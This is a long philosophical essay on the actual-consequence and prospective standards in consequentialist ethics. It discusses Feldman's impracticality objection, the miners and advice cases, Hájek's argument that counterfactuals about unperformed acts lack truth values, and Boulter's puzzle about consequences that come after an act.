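The usual answer to complaints that a moral standard is hard to use comes from Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*. Critics had rejected act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by how much good it does, because people who tried to apply it ran into practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales replied that these critics had not separated an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. A utilitarian who accepts the account can recommend any procedure that works, including one that never mentions utility. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should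 prescribe a procedure dominated by rules. Someone who refuses to steal or break promises saves a lot of time, and other people can rely on her.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, distinguished subjective from objective consequentialism, and many philosophers still use his terms. A subjective consequentialist tries, whenever she has a choice, to work out which act would do the most good and then to do it. An objective consequentialist judges acts by the actual-consequence standard, however the agent came to choose them. Someone can be committed to the objective standard and seldom think about it. A husband who weighed the general good before every visit to his wife would be a worse husband and would probably do less good.

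The prospective standard is a criterion of rightness, like Moore's. It is easy to confuse with Railton's subjective consequentialism, which is a way of deliberating. A prospectivist can agree that the husband should not calculate and still hold that his visit is right if it has the best prospects, whether or not he has thought about them.

Bales's distinction answers the complaint that utilitarians would have to spend their lives calculating, and it answers Singer if all he wants is a method. But it does not settle which method to use. By the actual-consequence standard, the best method is presumably the one that would in fact turn out best if adopted, and nobody knows which one that is either, so anyone who recommends a method has to judge it by its prospects.

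Cashiers look for a watermark because notes that have one are nearly always genuine. Jill's sensible procedure is to pick the best prospect, which means giving John drug A, an act that is certain to be wrong by the criterion. Her procedure is therefore like a check that passes only forgeries, which no cashier would use. A defender of the standard has to fall back on Graham's reply about small wrongs and large ones.

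A whole town can be in Jill's position. *Is Objective Consequentialism Self-Defeating?* (Sachs 2004), which builds on the work of the philosopher Donald Regan, describes residents who can either lay sandbags against a flood or stay at home and earn money for charity. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents and needs 6,000 of them at the river, but nobody knows how many it needs. If everyone stays at home, the flood destroys the town, yet each resident acts rightly by the actual-consequence standard, because one person's sandbags would have saved nothing. If everyone goes to the river, as a sensible mayor would still ask them to, the town survives but each resident acts wrongly, because the other 9,999 would have been enough.

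Moore might have said that people should do whatever will *probably* turn out best. He held that we may be justified in saying someone ought to do something, even if the claim is false, provided it is very probably true. The rule of doing what is probably best doesn't help Jill, and it is bad advice in other cases too. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, point out that a driver should not speed through a blind intersection on a country road, even though very probably no car is coming and speeding would then be best. If the hazard were a mud puddle, she might as well speed, although the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same.

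Suppose the chance of meeting the hazard is 1 in 50 and that, compared with slowing down, speeding through safely is 1 better, a collision is 1,000 worse, and a splash is 5 worse. If the risk is a collision, speeding has an expected value of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −19. If the risk is only a puddle, the expected value is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 5, or 0.88. Kolodny and MacFarlane's diagnosis, which they take from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is that knowing what the driver objectively ought to do in each possible situation tells us which outcomes are better than which, but to decide under uncertainty she also has to know how much better. Even a complete list of right acts would not provide those amounts, though a consequentialist can get them from his theory of what is good.

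### Whether expected value is easier to apply

Prospectivists often claim that their standard is more practical. Feldman quotes a textbook by Mark Timmons, who prefers expected value because people can apparently calculate it, at least in many cases. Feldman thinks expected value is harder to apply. The actual-consequence standard is already daunting, because an agent needs to know her alternatives, their total consequences until the end of time and the value of those consequences. Calculating expected values is "double-daunting", he writes, because she needs to know her alternatives, every possible outcome of each one, and the value and probability of every outcome, and then she has to do the arithmetic.

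He works through the task for Jill. In his simplified version of the case she has four alternatives, counting no treatment, and six possible outcomes among them. A real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, by a count that Feldman took from a website, and she could vary the doses and combine them. (There are about 288 million ways to choose just two.) He puts her alternatives at well over a million. By an outcome he means a complete way the world might go, and he thinks that at least thousands of these are possible for each alternative, for all Jill knows. Even with a flat million alternatives and a thousand outcomes each, the numbers come to this:

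| What Jill has to write down | Simplified case | Real case, at low estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 4 | 1 million |
| Possible outcomes, over all alternatives | 6 | 1 billion |
| Values | 6 | 1 billion |
| Probabilities | 6 | 1 billion |

If she wrote one number a second without stopping, she would need more than sixty years for the values and probabilities alone.

Jill has no opinion about most of these numbers. Feldman imagines an outcome in which the patient wakes up feeling so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has never thought about how good this outcome would be or how probable it is if she prescribes aspirin, so no number represents her opinion of either. Her evidence may support particular numbers, but she has no way to work them out.

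Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies defended a related rule, which uses the agent's average estimate of each objective chance, arguing that it needs only materials accessible to an ordinary agent's mind. Feldman replies that anybody can find a hammer, a chisel and a block of marble, but that doesn't mean ordinary people can carve Michelangelo's *David*.

At this point prospectivists usually settle for rough estimates. Smart allowed imprecise methods and thought that we might sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman replies that if prospectivists can guess, so can defenders of the actual-consequence standard. Relying on trustworthy advisers doesn't favor either standard, because a sage who could tell Jill which act had the greatest expected value might equally well tell her which would turn out best.

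Feldman is right that nobody could complete the full procedure, but a rough estimate of an option's prospects can be much more reliable than a rough guess at its results. To guess which drug will turn out best, Jill has to pick B or C, with an even chance of killing John. She can tell immediately that A has the best prospects, and she will be right even if her probabilities are some way off. She does have to leave out remote possibilities such as future Hitlers, which is reasonable only if those possibilities roughly cancel out.

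Feldman's count is a stronger objection to Singer. If a criterion must let people verify whether each act is right, then the prospective standard is not a criterion either, except in simplified cases. Anyone who rejects Moore's standard on Singer's grounds would also have to reject most of the alternatives to it. Feldman suspects that the objection from impracticality never had any merit, because he thinks Bales had already answered it.

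Feldman also denies that expected value determines who deserves blame. In one of his examples, a doctor looks up all the figures and checks his sums twice, but a burst of solar radiation has upset his calculator, so he prescribes the treatment with the lower expected value. Nobody could reasonably blame him. Another doctor, who has been drinking, gives up on his sums and hands over the first bottle in his drawer. It happens to have the greatest expected value, but he still deserves blame. Feldman's advice to someone who wants to avoid blame depends on her circumstances. She might consult an expert or follow conventional morality, and if she has few options and plenty of time, she might even calculate. If little is at stake and she knows almost nothing, she can flip a coin.

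### Inquiry, hindsight and advice

Three habits of conscientious people also support the actual-consequence standard: they look for more evidence before they act, they say "I should have done the other" when they learn the truth afterwards, and they defer to advisers who know more than they do. These habits would be easy to explain if what people ought to do depended on the facts. Prospectivists can explain the search for evidence better than their opponents can, and hindsight about as well, but they have serious difficulty explaining advice.

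Why should someone whose obligations depend on her evidence want more of it? Suppose Jill can have a free test that does not affect John's treatment. Whichever drug has the best prospects now will still be available after the test, so if the result does not change her mind, she has lost nothing. If some result would change her mind, it would do so because another drug had come to look better. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results, and let max EV be the expected value of whichever act has the most. Then

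Pr(e₁) × max EV(a | e₁) + Pr(e₂) × max EV(a | e₂) + … ≥ max EV(a)

The left side is what she can expect if she tests first, and the right side is what she can expect if she does not. The difference is the most she should be willing to pay for the test.

The objectivist's simpler explanation, that Jill wants to find out which drug she ought to prescribe, does not account for every test worth having. Suppose drug A comes in two strengths, one of which would leave John at 95 and the other at 85, and a blood test would show which is which. A is worth 90 on average without the test and 95 with it, so the test is worth 5. Yet it would tell Jill nothing about which drug she ought to prescribe, because both strengths of A are wrong by the actual-consequence standard and the test would not help her tell B from C. Conversely, if B and C would both cure John but one would work a minute sooner, a test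 could reveal the right act and still not be worth a trip to the laboratory.

The remaining case is the worried doctor, Jill, who wants to find out what she ought to do. She may be asking what she ought to do when she writes the prescription, on the evidence she will have by then. Oddly, her decision about whether to send off the sample would then help determine the answer to her question.

Jill's saying "I should have given him B" in hindsight is weaker evidence that she did wrong than it seems. Another doctor might have had excellent evidence that one drug would cure her patient and another would kill him, when the reverse was true. On learning the truth, that doctor would take back her judgment that the first drug was the one to give. Jill has no such judgment to take back, because she knew all along that A was not the best drug and has only learned from the laboratory which one was. If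 "I should have given him B" meant that she had done wrong, she could have said "I shouldn't be doing this" as she prescribed A, and hardly any sensible doctor would say that.

People also say such things when nobody thinks they chose badly. A man who bets on 16 at roulette and sees the ball land on 17 will say "I should have bet on 17". He means that he would have done so if he had known what he knows now, though he doesn't think he had any reason to at the time. Jill may mean the same about B.

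Advice is harder to explain in this way. Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss a case, which goes back to Regan, in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Water is about to flood the shafts, and there are enough sandbags to block only one. If the rescuers block the miners' shaft, all ten will live, but if they block the other, all ten will drown. If they block neither, the water will divide between the shafts and drown only the lowest miner. A rescuer concludes that she ought to block neither, much as Jill concludes that she ought to give drug A.

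Then someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuer, "No, you ought to block shaft A." Like the colleague who corrects Jill, he seems to be disagreeing, although he knows that she was right about her own evidence. Prospectivists cannot always reply that his words make his advice true by giving her new evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that if she has good reason to think he is lying, his words will not give her that evidence, yet he can still reasonably believe that she ought to block shaft A. They quote Judith Thomson, who said that when people ask her for moral advice, she tries to find out what is the case and does not limit herself to studying what they believe.

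Distinguishing senses of "ought" does not help either, because the rescuer and the adviser would then be talking past each other. In *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter thinks, much as Zimmerman does, that someone who asks "What ought I to do?" is asking about a single overall "ought".

So far the objectivist has the better explanation. But Kolodny and MacFarlane also describe an adviser who does not know where the miners are and only knows more than the rescuer about hydrology. She can see that the water will break down a clay wall in one place and a wall of sandbags in another, with these results:

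| Act | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | One drowns | One drowns |
| Block shaft B | All drown | All live |
| Block neither | All live | All drown |

She says, "No, you ought to block shaft A", because that will now guarantee that nine miners live. This is excellent advice, and she is disagreeing with the rescuer as plainly as the first adviser was. But by the actual-consequence standard her statement is false, and she knows it, because blocking shaft A is certain not to turn out best. Kolodny and MacFarlane use the case to show that two senses of "ought" would not be enough. The case raises an equal problem for the objectivist, who can explain advice from people who know all the relevant facts but not the advice we usually get, which comes from people who merely know more than we do.

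Suppose an omniscient adviser could tell the rescuers in the original case to block one of the shafts, but not which one, and they would pick the wrong one. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) points out that no benevolent omniscient adviser would then advise them to block a shaft, even though there is a particular shaft that they objectively ought to block.

The objectivist can also try a short argument. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A. The miners are in shaft A. So the rescuers ought to block shaft A, whatever they know. Both premises seem true, and the rescuers would naturally accept the first while deliberating.

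Kolodny and MacFarlane deny that the conclusion follows, although this means rejecting *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. On their account, a claim about what someone ought to do is true or false only relative to a body of information. The words "if the miners are in shaft A" add a supposition to that information. Blocking shaft A is best given the supposition, but not necessarily on the original information alone. They admit that giving up *modus ponens* may seem insane, but they argue that the rule remains safe whenever we know the premises, and in most reasoning about plain facts, such as whether the miners have a jackhammer.

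If people assess these claims by their own information, both advisers can disagree with the rescuer, and the hydrologist does not have to say anything she knows is false. Prospectivists would have to accept that the truth about what someone ought to do can depend on evidence that person lacks. But they would not have to accept that it depends on all the facts, or that the rescuer was making a mistake.

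*What You Ought to Believe*, a handout by MacFarlane and Kolodny, gives a simpler case with the same structure. Someone tosses a coin, and a person who has not seen the result says that she ought to believe neither that it landed heads nor that it landed tails. A friend who has peeked can correct her and tell her to believe that it landed heads, but hardly anyone would say that she had been wrong to keep an open mind.

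## Comparing an act with acts that were never done

The actual-consequence standard compares what an agent did with everything she could have done instead, so it often depends on how a coin that was never tossed would have landed. Nobody can check that by looking, as the friend who peeked did with a coin that had already landed.

Marcus Singer complained in 1977 that the actual-consequence standard requires people to know the actual consequences of acts never performed. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the problem is worse than ignorance, because those acts have no consequences to know. Suppose you could help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and you help her. Going to the pub has no consequences, because you did not go. So if the right act is literally the one that *has* the best consequences, you cannot fail to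 do it, since the act you perform is the only one with any consequences and therefore has both the best and the worst.

Presumably nobody means that. Careful statements of the standard say that an act is right if no available alternative *would* in fact have turned out better. This makes the standard rely on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Hájek's main argument is that the counterfactuals it relies on are hardly ever true.

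### The coin nobody tossed

Suppose that some events happen by chance, as quantum mechanics suggests, and that how a tossed coin lands is one of them. If you had gone to the pub, somebody there would have tossed a coin that in fact stayed in his pocket. Hájek thinks it is laughable to say that the coin would have landed heads, and just as laughable to say that it would have landed tails, because it might have landed either way.

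The usual theories of counterfactuals support Hájek. According to David Lewis, "if *p* had happened, *q* would have happened" is true if and only if *q* happens in all the *p*-worlds (possible worlds where *p* happens) that are most similar to ours. In some of the most similar worlds where you go to the pub, the coin lands heads, and in others it lands tails, so it is false that it would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails. Robert Stalnaker thought that there is always exactly one most similar world, but that in a case like this it is indeterminate which. Each claim is then neither true nor false, like the claim that Sherlock Holmes had an odd number of hairs. Hájek prefers to call both claims false, but his argument requires only that neither is true.

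He rejects Lewis's account. In a later talk, *A Chancy Theory of Counterfactuals* (2025), he proposed that a counterfactual of the form "if *p* had happened, *q* would have happened" is true if and only if the chance of *q* given *p* was 1 shortly beforehand. The claim that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads fails that test, as does the claim that it would have landed tails.

The result of one coin toss seldom matters much. But which sperm reaches which egg is also a matter of chance, and a delay of a few seconds can change who is born, whether it comes from going to the pub or from helping the stranger with her shopping. Lenman used such effects to argue that we are clueless. He also wondered, in a single sentence, whether there might be nothing here "for even God to know", and Hájek's paper is largely a defence of that sentence.

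In the drug case, it may be true that drug B would have been better for John's skin but not that it would have turned out better overall. The chemistry of the drugs was settled before Jill chose, so if B is the cure, it seems true that B would have cured John. But the actual-consequence standard counts total consequences, and a completely cured John might go out on an evening when a half-cured John would have stayed at home. From then on, the two histories would contain different people.

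### Why determinism does not settle it

In a deterministic world, the state of everything at one moment and the laws of nature determine everything that happens later. So there would seem to be a fact about what would have happened if you had gone to the pub, even if nobody could work it out.

"If you had gone to the pub" does not specify a single state of the world. You could have arrived 17 milliseconds after 6:03 and 24 seconds, or 18 milliseconds after. Hájek finds it as absurd to say that you would have arrived at one particular time as to say how the coin would have landed. And if tiny differences in timing affect who is born, some of the histories that begin with your going to the pub include a run of new Buddhas and Einsteins, while others include new Hitlers and Stalins.

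An objectivist could reply that she does not need one exact history of what would have happened. If the actual history, in which you helped the old lady, has a value of 0, and every way of going to the pub would have led to a value between −50 and −10, then helping was right. But if the range is more like −1,000,000 to +1,000,000, it is neither true that going to the pub would have turned out better nor true that it would have turned out worse.

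She could also describe the alternative more exactly, down to the millisecond and the movement of each finger. Nobody can choose between acts described that finely, a difficulty Hájek calls clumsiness. Even a description that exact would not determine the future. Greaves, in the article on cluelessness, claims that under determinism there is a fact about which possible world would be realised if an agent performed a given act, provided the act is described precisely enough. Hájek objects that one person's movements are a minute part of the world, and the laws determine the future only from the state of the whole world.

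### A wheel of fortune

Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, imagines a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors. You can take $20 or spin the wheel, which pays $100 if it lands on red and nothing if it lands on black. Only the money matters. Where the wheel stops depends on exactly how hard you push it.

Suppose you take the $20 instead of spinning the wheel. Hare holds that, even if the wheel is deterministic, there is no fact about whether you would have got red if you had spun. One push would have brought up red and a very slightly harder one black, and nothing determines which push you would have given.

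If you spin and get black, though, you can make the comparison, because you would have had $20 no matter how you had declined. So whether you can compare the outcomes depends on which option you took.

One can state the actual-consequence standard in two ways that look equivalent:

- An act is right if and only if no alternative would have turned out better.
- An act is right if and only if it turned out at least as well as each alternative would have.

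Taking the $20 is right on the first wording. Spinning would have turned out better only if you would have got red, and it is not true that you would have. Taking the $20 is not right on the second wording, because it is also not true that you would have got black.

Both sentences can also be read another way. Someone who asks whether you have stopped smoking assumes that you used to smoke, and if you never did, neither "yes" nor "no" seems true. Philosophers call this presupposition failure. Similarly, anyone who compares what you did with the alternative may be assuming that the alternative would have had a definite outcome. If it would not have had one, then taking the $20 was neither right nor wrong.

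| How one reads the standard | You take the $20 | You spin and get black | You spin and get red |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative would have turned out better | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The act turned out at least as well as each alternative would have | Not right | Not right | Right |
| Each alternative must have a definite outcome to compare | No verdict | Wrong | Right |

On the second wording, the only way to act rightly is to spin and be lucky.

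If all consequences count until the end of time, every alternative the agent passes up is like the spin. Pruss (2008), in *Consequentialism and counterfactuals*, noticed that on the first wording, if there are no true counterfactuals about the results of acts that nobody performed, every act is right, because no alternative *would* have been better. A man who goes on a killing spree when he could have given money to Oxfam then acts rightly. On the second wording, nobody has ever acted rightly, including the people who gave to Oxfam. On the presupposition reading, there is no verdict on the killer or the donors. Hájek takes it as a platitude that giving to Oxfam is better than serial killing, and thinks a moral theory that cannot yield this result is absurd.

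The two wordings are equivalent if a principle called *conditional excluded middle* is true. According to this principle, either the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, or it would not have. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz report in *Illusions of Commutativity* that the principle has become more popular because the way people talk seems to support it. For example, "It's not true that the coin would have landed heads" sounds like another way to say that it would not have.

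The principle helps an objectivist less than one might expect. Stalnaker accepts it. Whichever world one picks as the most similar, the coin lands heads or tails there, so he counts "it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" as true, though neither half is true by itself. Likewise, whichever world one picks for each option, one of your options turns out at least as well as the rest. So it is true that one of your options is right, but there may be no particular option that can truly be called right.

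Vessel (2003), in *Counterfactuals for Consequentialists*, drew a different lesson from a similar case. A demon invites a utilitarian called Sam to flip a coin, and the results differ drastically depending on whether he accepts and how the coin lands. Suppose he flips it and gets heads. Lewis and Stalnaker both hold that it is then automatically true that the coin would land heads if Sam flipped it. Vessel, who is sympathetic to objective consequentialism, argues that this does not follow, since Sam had no way to ensure heads.

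If Vessel is right, an objectivist who judges every option by what *would* happen cannot judge even the acts that people perform, and the last two columns of the table lose their entries. She can restore them by judging the act someone performed by what did happen, and the others by what would have happened. Hájek worries that this applies different standards to different options. That seems a minor problem, since the actual-consequence standard holds that what did happen matters, but this method still leaves the first column empty.

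Hare uses such cases to separate two possible meanings of "objectively ought". It might mean what an omniscient being with your interests at heart would want you to do, or it might mean what you have most reason to do. Suppose you are about to spin and will get black. An omniscient friend would want you to take the $20. But "if you spin, you will get black" is true only because you are going to spin. If you took the money, it would not be true. Hare argues that a fact that would not hold if you acted on it cannot be a reason for you to act, so you still have most reason to spin.

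Critics have replied that this rules out too many reasons. A headache is an excellent reason to take an aspirin, even though taking it will end the headache. The reply seems right about headaches, but the man who took the aspirin did have a headache, which the aspirin removed, whereas someone who takes the $20 can't truly say afterwards that he escaped a black.

### The doomsday device

In the wheel case it hardly matters if the standard yields no verdict. Hájek also describes a psychopath who is thinking of connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin. The device would destroy the world if the coin landed heads and do nothing if it landed tails. What would happen if he connected it?

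It is not true that billions of people would die. They might die and they might not, each with a chance of one half. So if the psychopath's options are to be judged by what would happen, the deaths of billions of people do not count against connecting the device. With about eight billion people in the world, the expected loss is

0.5 × 8 billion + 0.5 × 0 = 4 billion lives

and that number is surely the reason it would be monstrous to connect it.

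Suppose the psychopath would get a little amusement from connecting the device but decides not to. By the second wording, he does not act rightly. If the coin had landed tails, he would have had his amusement without harming anyone, so it is not true that connecting the device would have turned out no better. A policewoman who gives up her evening to stop him does not act rightly either, because it is not true that the world would have been worse if she had stayed at home. By the first wording they both act rightly, but for a bad reason that has nothing to do with the eight billion people.

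If he connects the device and the coin lands tails, the standard clearly implies that he acted rightly. Moore could accept that and add that the man deserves the strongest condemnation. The harder problem for Moore's view is the case where nobody connects the device, because then there is no outcome to appeal to.

One might answer that if the psychopath connected the device, he would certainly expose everyone to a terrible risk, and that this is bad in itself. Hájek finds that this reply undervalues the badness of the act, since it counts the risk but not the deaths. One could correct for this by treating an even chance of death for eight billion people as equivalent to four billion deaths. But then if the coin landed heads, the risk and the deaths together would be equivalent to twelve billion deaths, which is more than the number of people in the world.

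Hájek concludes that objectivists face a dilemma. If they admit that the counterfactuals are not true, their theory gives no verdict in cases where the right verdict should be obvious. If they insist that the counterfactuals are true, they have to explain what makes them true.

### Facts about what would have happened

Hájek was still presenting the paper at Harvard in April 2025, and no one seems to have published a reply yet. But philosophers working mostly on other questions have developed several defences that an objectivist can use.

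The boldest of them is to say that there are facts about how untossed coins would have landed. In the sixteenth century the Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Hájek lists John Hawthorne, Sarah Moss and Orri Stefánsson among the modern philosophers who hold that for anything that might have happened there is a complete history that would have followed. On the view he attributes to them, this is true because of a basic kind of fact that does not consist in anything else. Stefánsson named such facts *counterfacts*. Someone who believes in them can still find it ridiculous to claim that you would have arrived at the pub at exactly 17 milliseconds past, because nobody could know it. Similarly, some philosophers think there is an exact number of grains at which a collection of sand becomes a heap, though it would be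 ridiculous to name one.

The best argument for counterfacts is an analogy with truths about the future. Many of us think that "this coin will land heads" can be true now if the coin later lands heads, although the chance of heads is only one half. "Would" is the past tense of "will", so perhaps a counterfactual is just a prediction from a starting point that never came about.

Hájek replies that we can wait for a prediction to come true, and when it does, an ordinary event makes it true, but no such event makes it true that an untossed coin would have landed heads. If there are counterfacts, two worlds could be exactly alike in everything that happens and in all their laws, and differ only in how a coin that stayed in someone's pocket would have landed. There would have to be a vast number of such facts. Since they could presumably have been different, there would also have to be further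 facts about how they would have differed, and so on without end.

Khoo (2021), in *No fact of the middle*, uses regret to argue that there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Suppose someone offers you $1,000 if a fair coin lands heads, and you lose nothing if it lands tails. You turn the offer down out of laziness, and nobody tosses the coin. You can obviously regret that. But if there were a fact about how the coin would have landed, you could not know it, and so, Khoo argues, you could not know whether your regret was fitting. He admits that if there is no such fact, it is not true that the coin would have landed heads, yet it seems that, for all we know, it would have. He offers a way to resolve this problem.

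An objectivist could answer Khoo as Moore answered the question about blame, by saying that regret depends on what you could have known and rightness does not. That seems a fair reply. But counterfacts would not help much with the doomsday device. Suppose it is a basic, undetectable fact that the coin would have landed tails. Then it would have been right to connect the device, and the psychopath who was looking forward to his amusement acted wrongly when he left it alone. Counterfacts give the objectivist a verdict, but it depends on how the coin would have landed and takes no account of the chance of killing everyone.

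### Holding the rest of the world fixed

A more modest defence starts from an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone offers you a bet that a coin will land heads, and you decline. The coin is tossed and lands heads. Most people would say that if you had bet, you would have won. They assume that the coin would have landed the same way because your bet does not affect the toss, though some philosophers dispute this. By the same reasoning, if you had gone to the pub, nearly everything else would have happened as it did, so we do not need to specify the whole world from scratch. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, works with counterfactuals of this kind, which hold fixed whatever the supposed event does not causally influence.

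An objectivist also needs counterfactuals that reflect what an act would bring about. In *Action-guiding counterfactuals*, Pruss (2026) imagines Alice, who by nature cannot lie and knows everything about human affairs, but has no power to change them except by answering questions. You ask her whether there is poverty. She reasons that if she were to say there was none, there would be none, since she can't say anything false. So, for the good of humanity, she says there is none. This is absurd, though her premise seems true. Whatever is wrong with her reasoning, she cannot abolish poverty by saying it doesn't exist.

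The defence also answers Heath White's comment on Pruss's earlier post. White suggested that the outcomes could be indeterminate as long as their *relative* values were not, but he wondered how. This is possible if the chancy events are the same whichever option the agent takes. For example, you might choose between two bets on a coin that someone will toss anyway, one paying $10 for heads and the other $5. If you take the second bet and the coin lands heads, the first would have paid $5 more. Pruss thought that doubts about outcomes generally carry over to their relative values, and in the long run they do, unless the chancy events are the same.

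How much stays the same depends on what counts as having nothing to do with the act. *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence* (Noordhof 2005) reports a dispute about this. Noordhof had proposed holding fixed whatever is probabilistically independent of the supposed event, while Jonathan Schaffer argued for holding fixed whatever is causally independent of it. Suppose that I toss a coin, it lands heads, and we ask what would have happened if you had tossed it instead. Changing who tosses the coin leaves the chance of heads at one half, so a simple version of the probabilistic test would hold the result fixed and your toss would have landed heads too, which seems wrong. The causal test leaves the result open, because your toss would have been a different event.

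The causal test gives more believable answers, but it leaves much less of the world fixed. Hájek points out that any movement disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field, and that this disturbance spreads at the speed of light. Strictly speaking, then, almost nothing in your future is causally independent of whether you go to the pub. One could ignore influences that small, but the argument that a few seconds' delay changes who is born depends on counting small influences.

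Determinism makes it harder still to hold things fixed. In a deterministic world, you could have gone to the pub only if a law of nature had been broken or the past had been different, all the way back to the Big Bang. Lewis assumes a small violation of the laws just before your decision, while Cian Dorr assumes a slightly different past. Hájek notes that many small violations, or many slightly different pasts, may have got you to the pub in exactly the same way but led to different results later. He adds that counterfactuals depend on what is salient when people utter them and how much precision the occasion demands. If rightness depends on counterfactuals, it seems that whether an act was right could also depend on these things, which is hard to believe.

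So the defence supports comparisons of outcomes close to the act, such as "drug B would have cured John" or "you would have had $20 if you hadn't spun", but not comparisons of everything that happens afterwards.

Some theories of harm also rely on such comparisons. On one common account, an event harms someone to the extent that she would have been better off without it. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that this account runs into difficulty if physical processes are as chancy as our best physics suggests. Hájek extends his own argument to any moral theory that gives some weight to long-term results, including versions of deontology and virtue ethics. Courts and doctors routinely compare what happened with what would have happened, but they ask about limited effects over limited periods, whereas consequentialists need the sum of all effects.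 So this everyday practice need not show that Hájek's argument proves too much.

### Three ways to repair the standard

Hájek considers three changes that might save consequentialism. The first is to count only consequences that are fairly near and not too specific. For example, most people would accept that if you had gone to the pub, you would have enjoyed yourself for an hour or two, regardless of the millisecond you arrived. Hájek thinks this is false, because you might have got into a fight, but he admits that his view is the surprising one and does not rest his case on it.

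This change fails anyway, because the doomsday device would act immediately and its effect is unspecific enough, yet it is still not true that billions would die. The change also excludes distant harms, which consequentialists care about. Under a standard that ignores consequences after fifty years, a company does nothing wrong by burying waste in drums that will leak in two hundred years. Any cut-off would have to come from the limits of what is true about unperformed acts, and those limits have no obvious connection with what matters.

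The second change replaces counterfactuals with objective chances, as the chance-relative version of the prospective standard does. An act that nobody performs has no consequences, but an outcome can still have a chance now, given that act. The chance that a coin lands heads given that you go to the pub is one half, whether or not you go. With the device, the expected loss is four billion lives. With the wheel, if the sectors are equally wide, the expected value of spinning is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, so spinning is right even if the wheel stops on black.

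Chances are also much less sensitive to detail than outcomes. Whether a spin brings up red depends on the exact push, but the chance of red is about the same for any ordinary push. Hájek compares the effects of our acts with a Galton board, on which balls fall through rows of pegs into bins. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but if you release the balls a little further to the left, the whole heap moves to the left. Similarly, he thinks we can be almost certain that serial killing shifts the chances towards worse histories than giving to Oxfam does, even though we have no idea what either will lead to.

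The comparison is convincing for Oxfam and serial killing, but less so for a programme like the one in Greaves's example, which saves children's lives and may also strain the water supply. The pegs on a Galton board are evenly spaced, so they do not push the balls one way more than the other. Nobody knows whether the indirect effects of saving lives are similarly balanced or tend systematically in one direction. There may then be a fact about which option has the better chances, but that does not mean that anybody has evidence of which one it is.

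Using chances also requires that enough of them exist. In a deterministic world, one might expect every chance to be 0 or 1, and the chance of an outcome given an act that was never going to happen might then be undefined. Hájek relies on theories such as Barry Loewer's, which draws on statistical mechanics and assigns chances very widely. He also argues that a chance given an act can exist even if the act itself has no chance, and that a consequentialist only needs to know which of two chances is greater. These assumptions are contestable, but physics and biology already use chances and do not need counterfacts.

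A theory based on present tendencies still makes rightness depend only on the value and chances of possible results, not on which results actually occur, though Pruss (2008) thought such a theory would sound less and less like consequentialism. When Alice bought the runaway a bus ticket, the chance of a fatal accident was presumably tiny, so by this standard she acted rightly. But if a brake line was already cracked, the chance may have been close to 1, and she acted wrongly. Jill still ought to prescribe B if B is the cure. A standard based on chances is still objective in Moore's sense, since an agent may have no way of knowing what it requires.

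The last change is to use subjective or evidential probabilities instead of chances, which gives the belief-relative and evidence-relative versions. To connect the two kinds of probability, Hájek uses a rule that Lewis called the Principal Principle. If C is a rational person's degree of belief and ch is the objective chance, then

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

Someone who is certain that the chance of A is 30 per cent should be 30 per cent confident of A. If she does not know the chance, she should average over what it might be. Jill thinks it equally likely that B's chance of curing John is 1 and that it is 0, so her confidence that B will cure him should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and drug A again has the best prospects. The donor can use what she knows about chances in the same way. If she is nearly certain that giving to Oxfam has better chances than killing people, her own probabilities should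 also favour giving.

This also gives another way to reach a conclusion that Greaves drew from the principle of indifference. Hájek is sceptical of that principle, even in simple cases like the stranger's shopping. He would rather say that small variations in how we act barely change the chances of distant events, and that a rational person who knows this will not let such variations affect her choice. If her probabilities are too vague to rank her options, he thinks it may be indeterminate which option is right.

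Indeterminacy therefore remains on the prospective standard, but for a different reason. The donor cannot rank her options because her evidence is incomplete, and more evidence might let her rank them. More evidence would not help in the pub case if there is no fact about what would have happened there.

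## Whether an act can be right because of events still to come

Hájek's doubts about unperformed acts do not apply to the consequences of an act that somebody performs, because those consequences are real. But nearly all of them come after the act. If Jill prescribes drug B on Monday and it clears John's skin on Friday, the actual-consequence standard implies that Friday's cure helps to make Monday's act right. Some philosophers think this is impossible, because the cure does not yet exist on Monday.

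### Boulter's six propositions

Boulter (2017), in *Can Consequences Be Right-Makers?*, states the problem as six propositions. Each looks plausible, but he argues that they cannot all be true:

1. Human acts can be right or wrong.
2. If an act is right, some property of it makes it right, which may be a relation to something else.
3. Only an act's consequences make it right.
4. A real relation requires the things it relates to exist at the same time.
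5. If an act is right, it is right when the agent performs it.
6. The consequences that make an act right do not all exist while the agent is performing it.

If Jill's act is right, then by (5) it is right on Monday, and by (2) and (3) it is right because of its relation to its consequences, including the cure. By (4), the cure must then exist on Monday, but by (6) it does not.

Boulter illustrates (4) with the example that Tim is really taller than Tom only if both men and their heights exist. He gives two reasons for (5). First, people deliberate to find out what they ought to do now, so they assume that the act they settle on will be right when they do it. Second, a thing that no longer exists cannot acquire new properties, so an act that was neither right nor wrong on Monday cannot become right on Friday.

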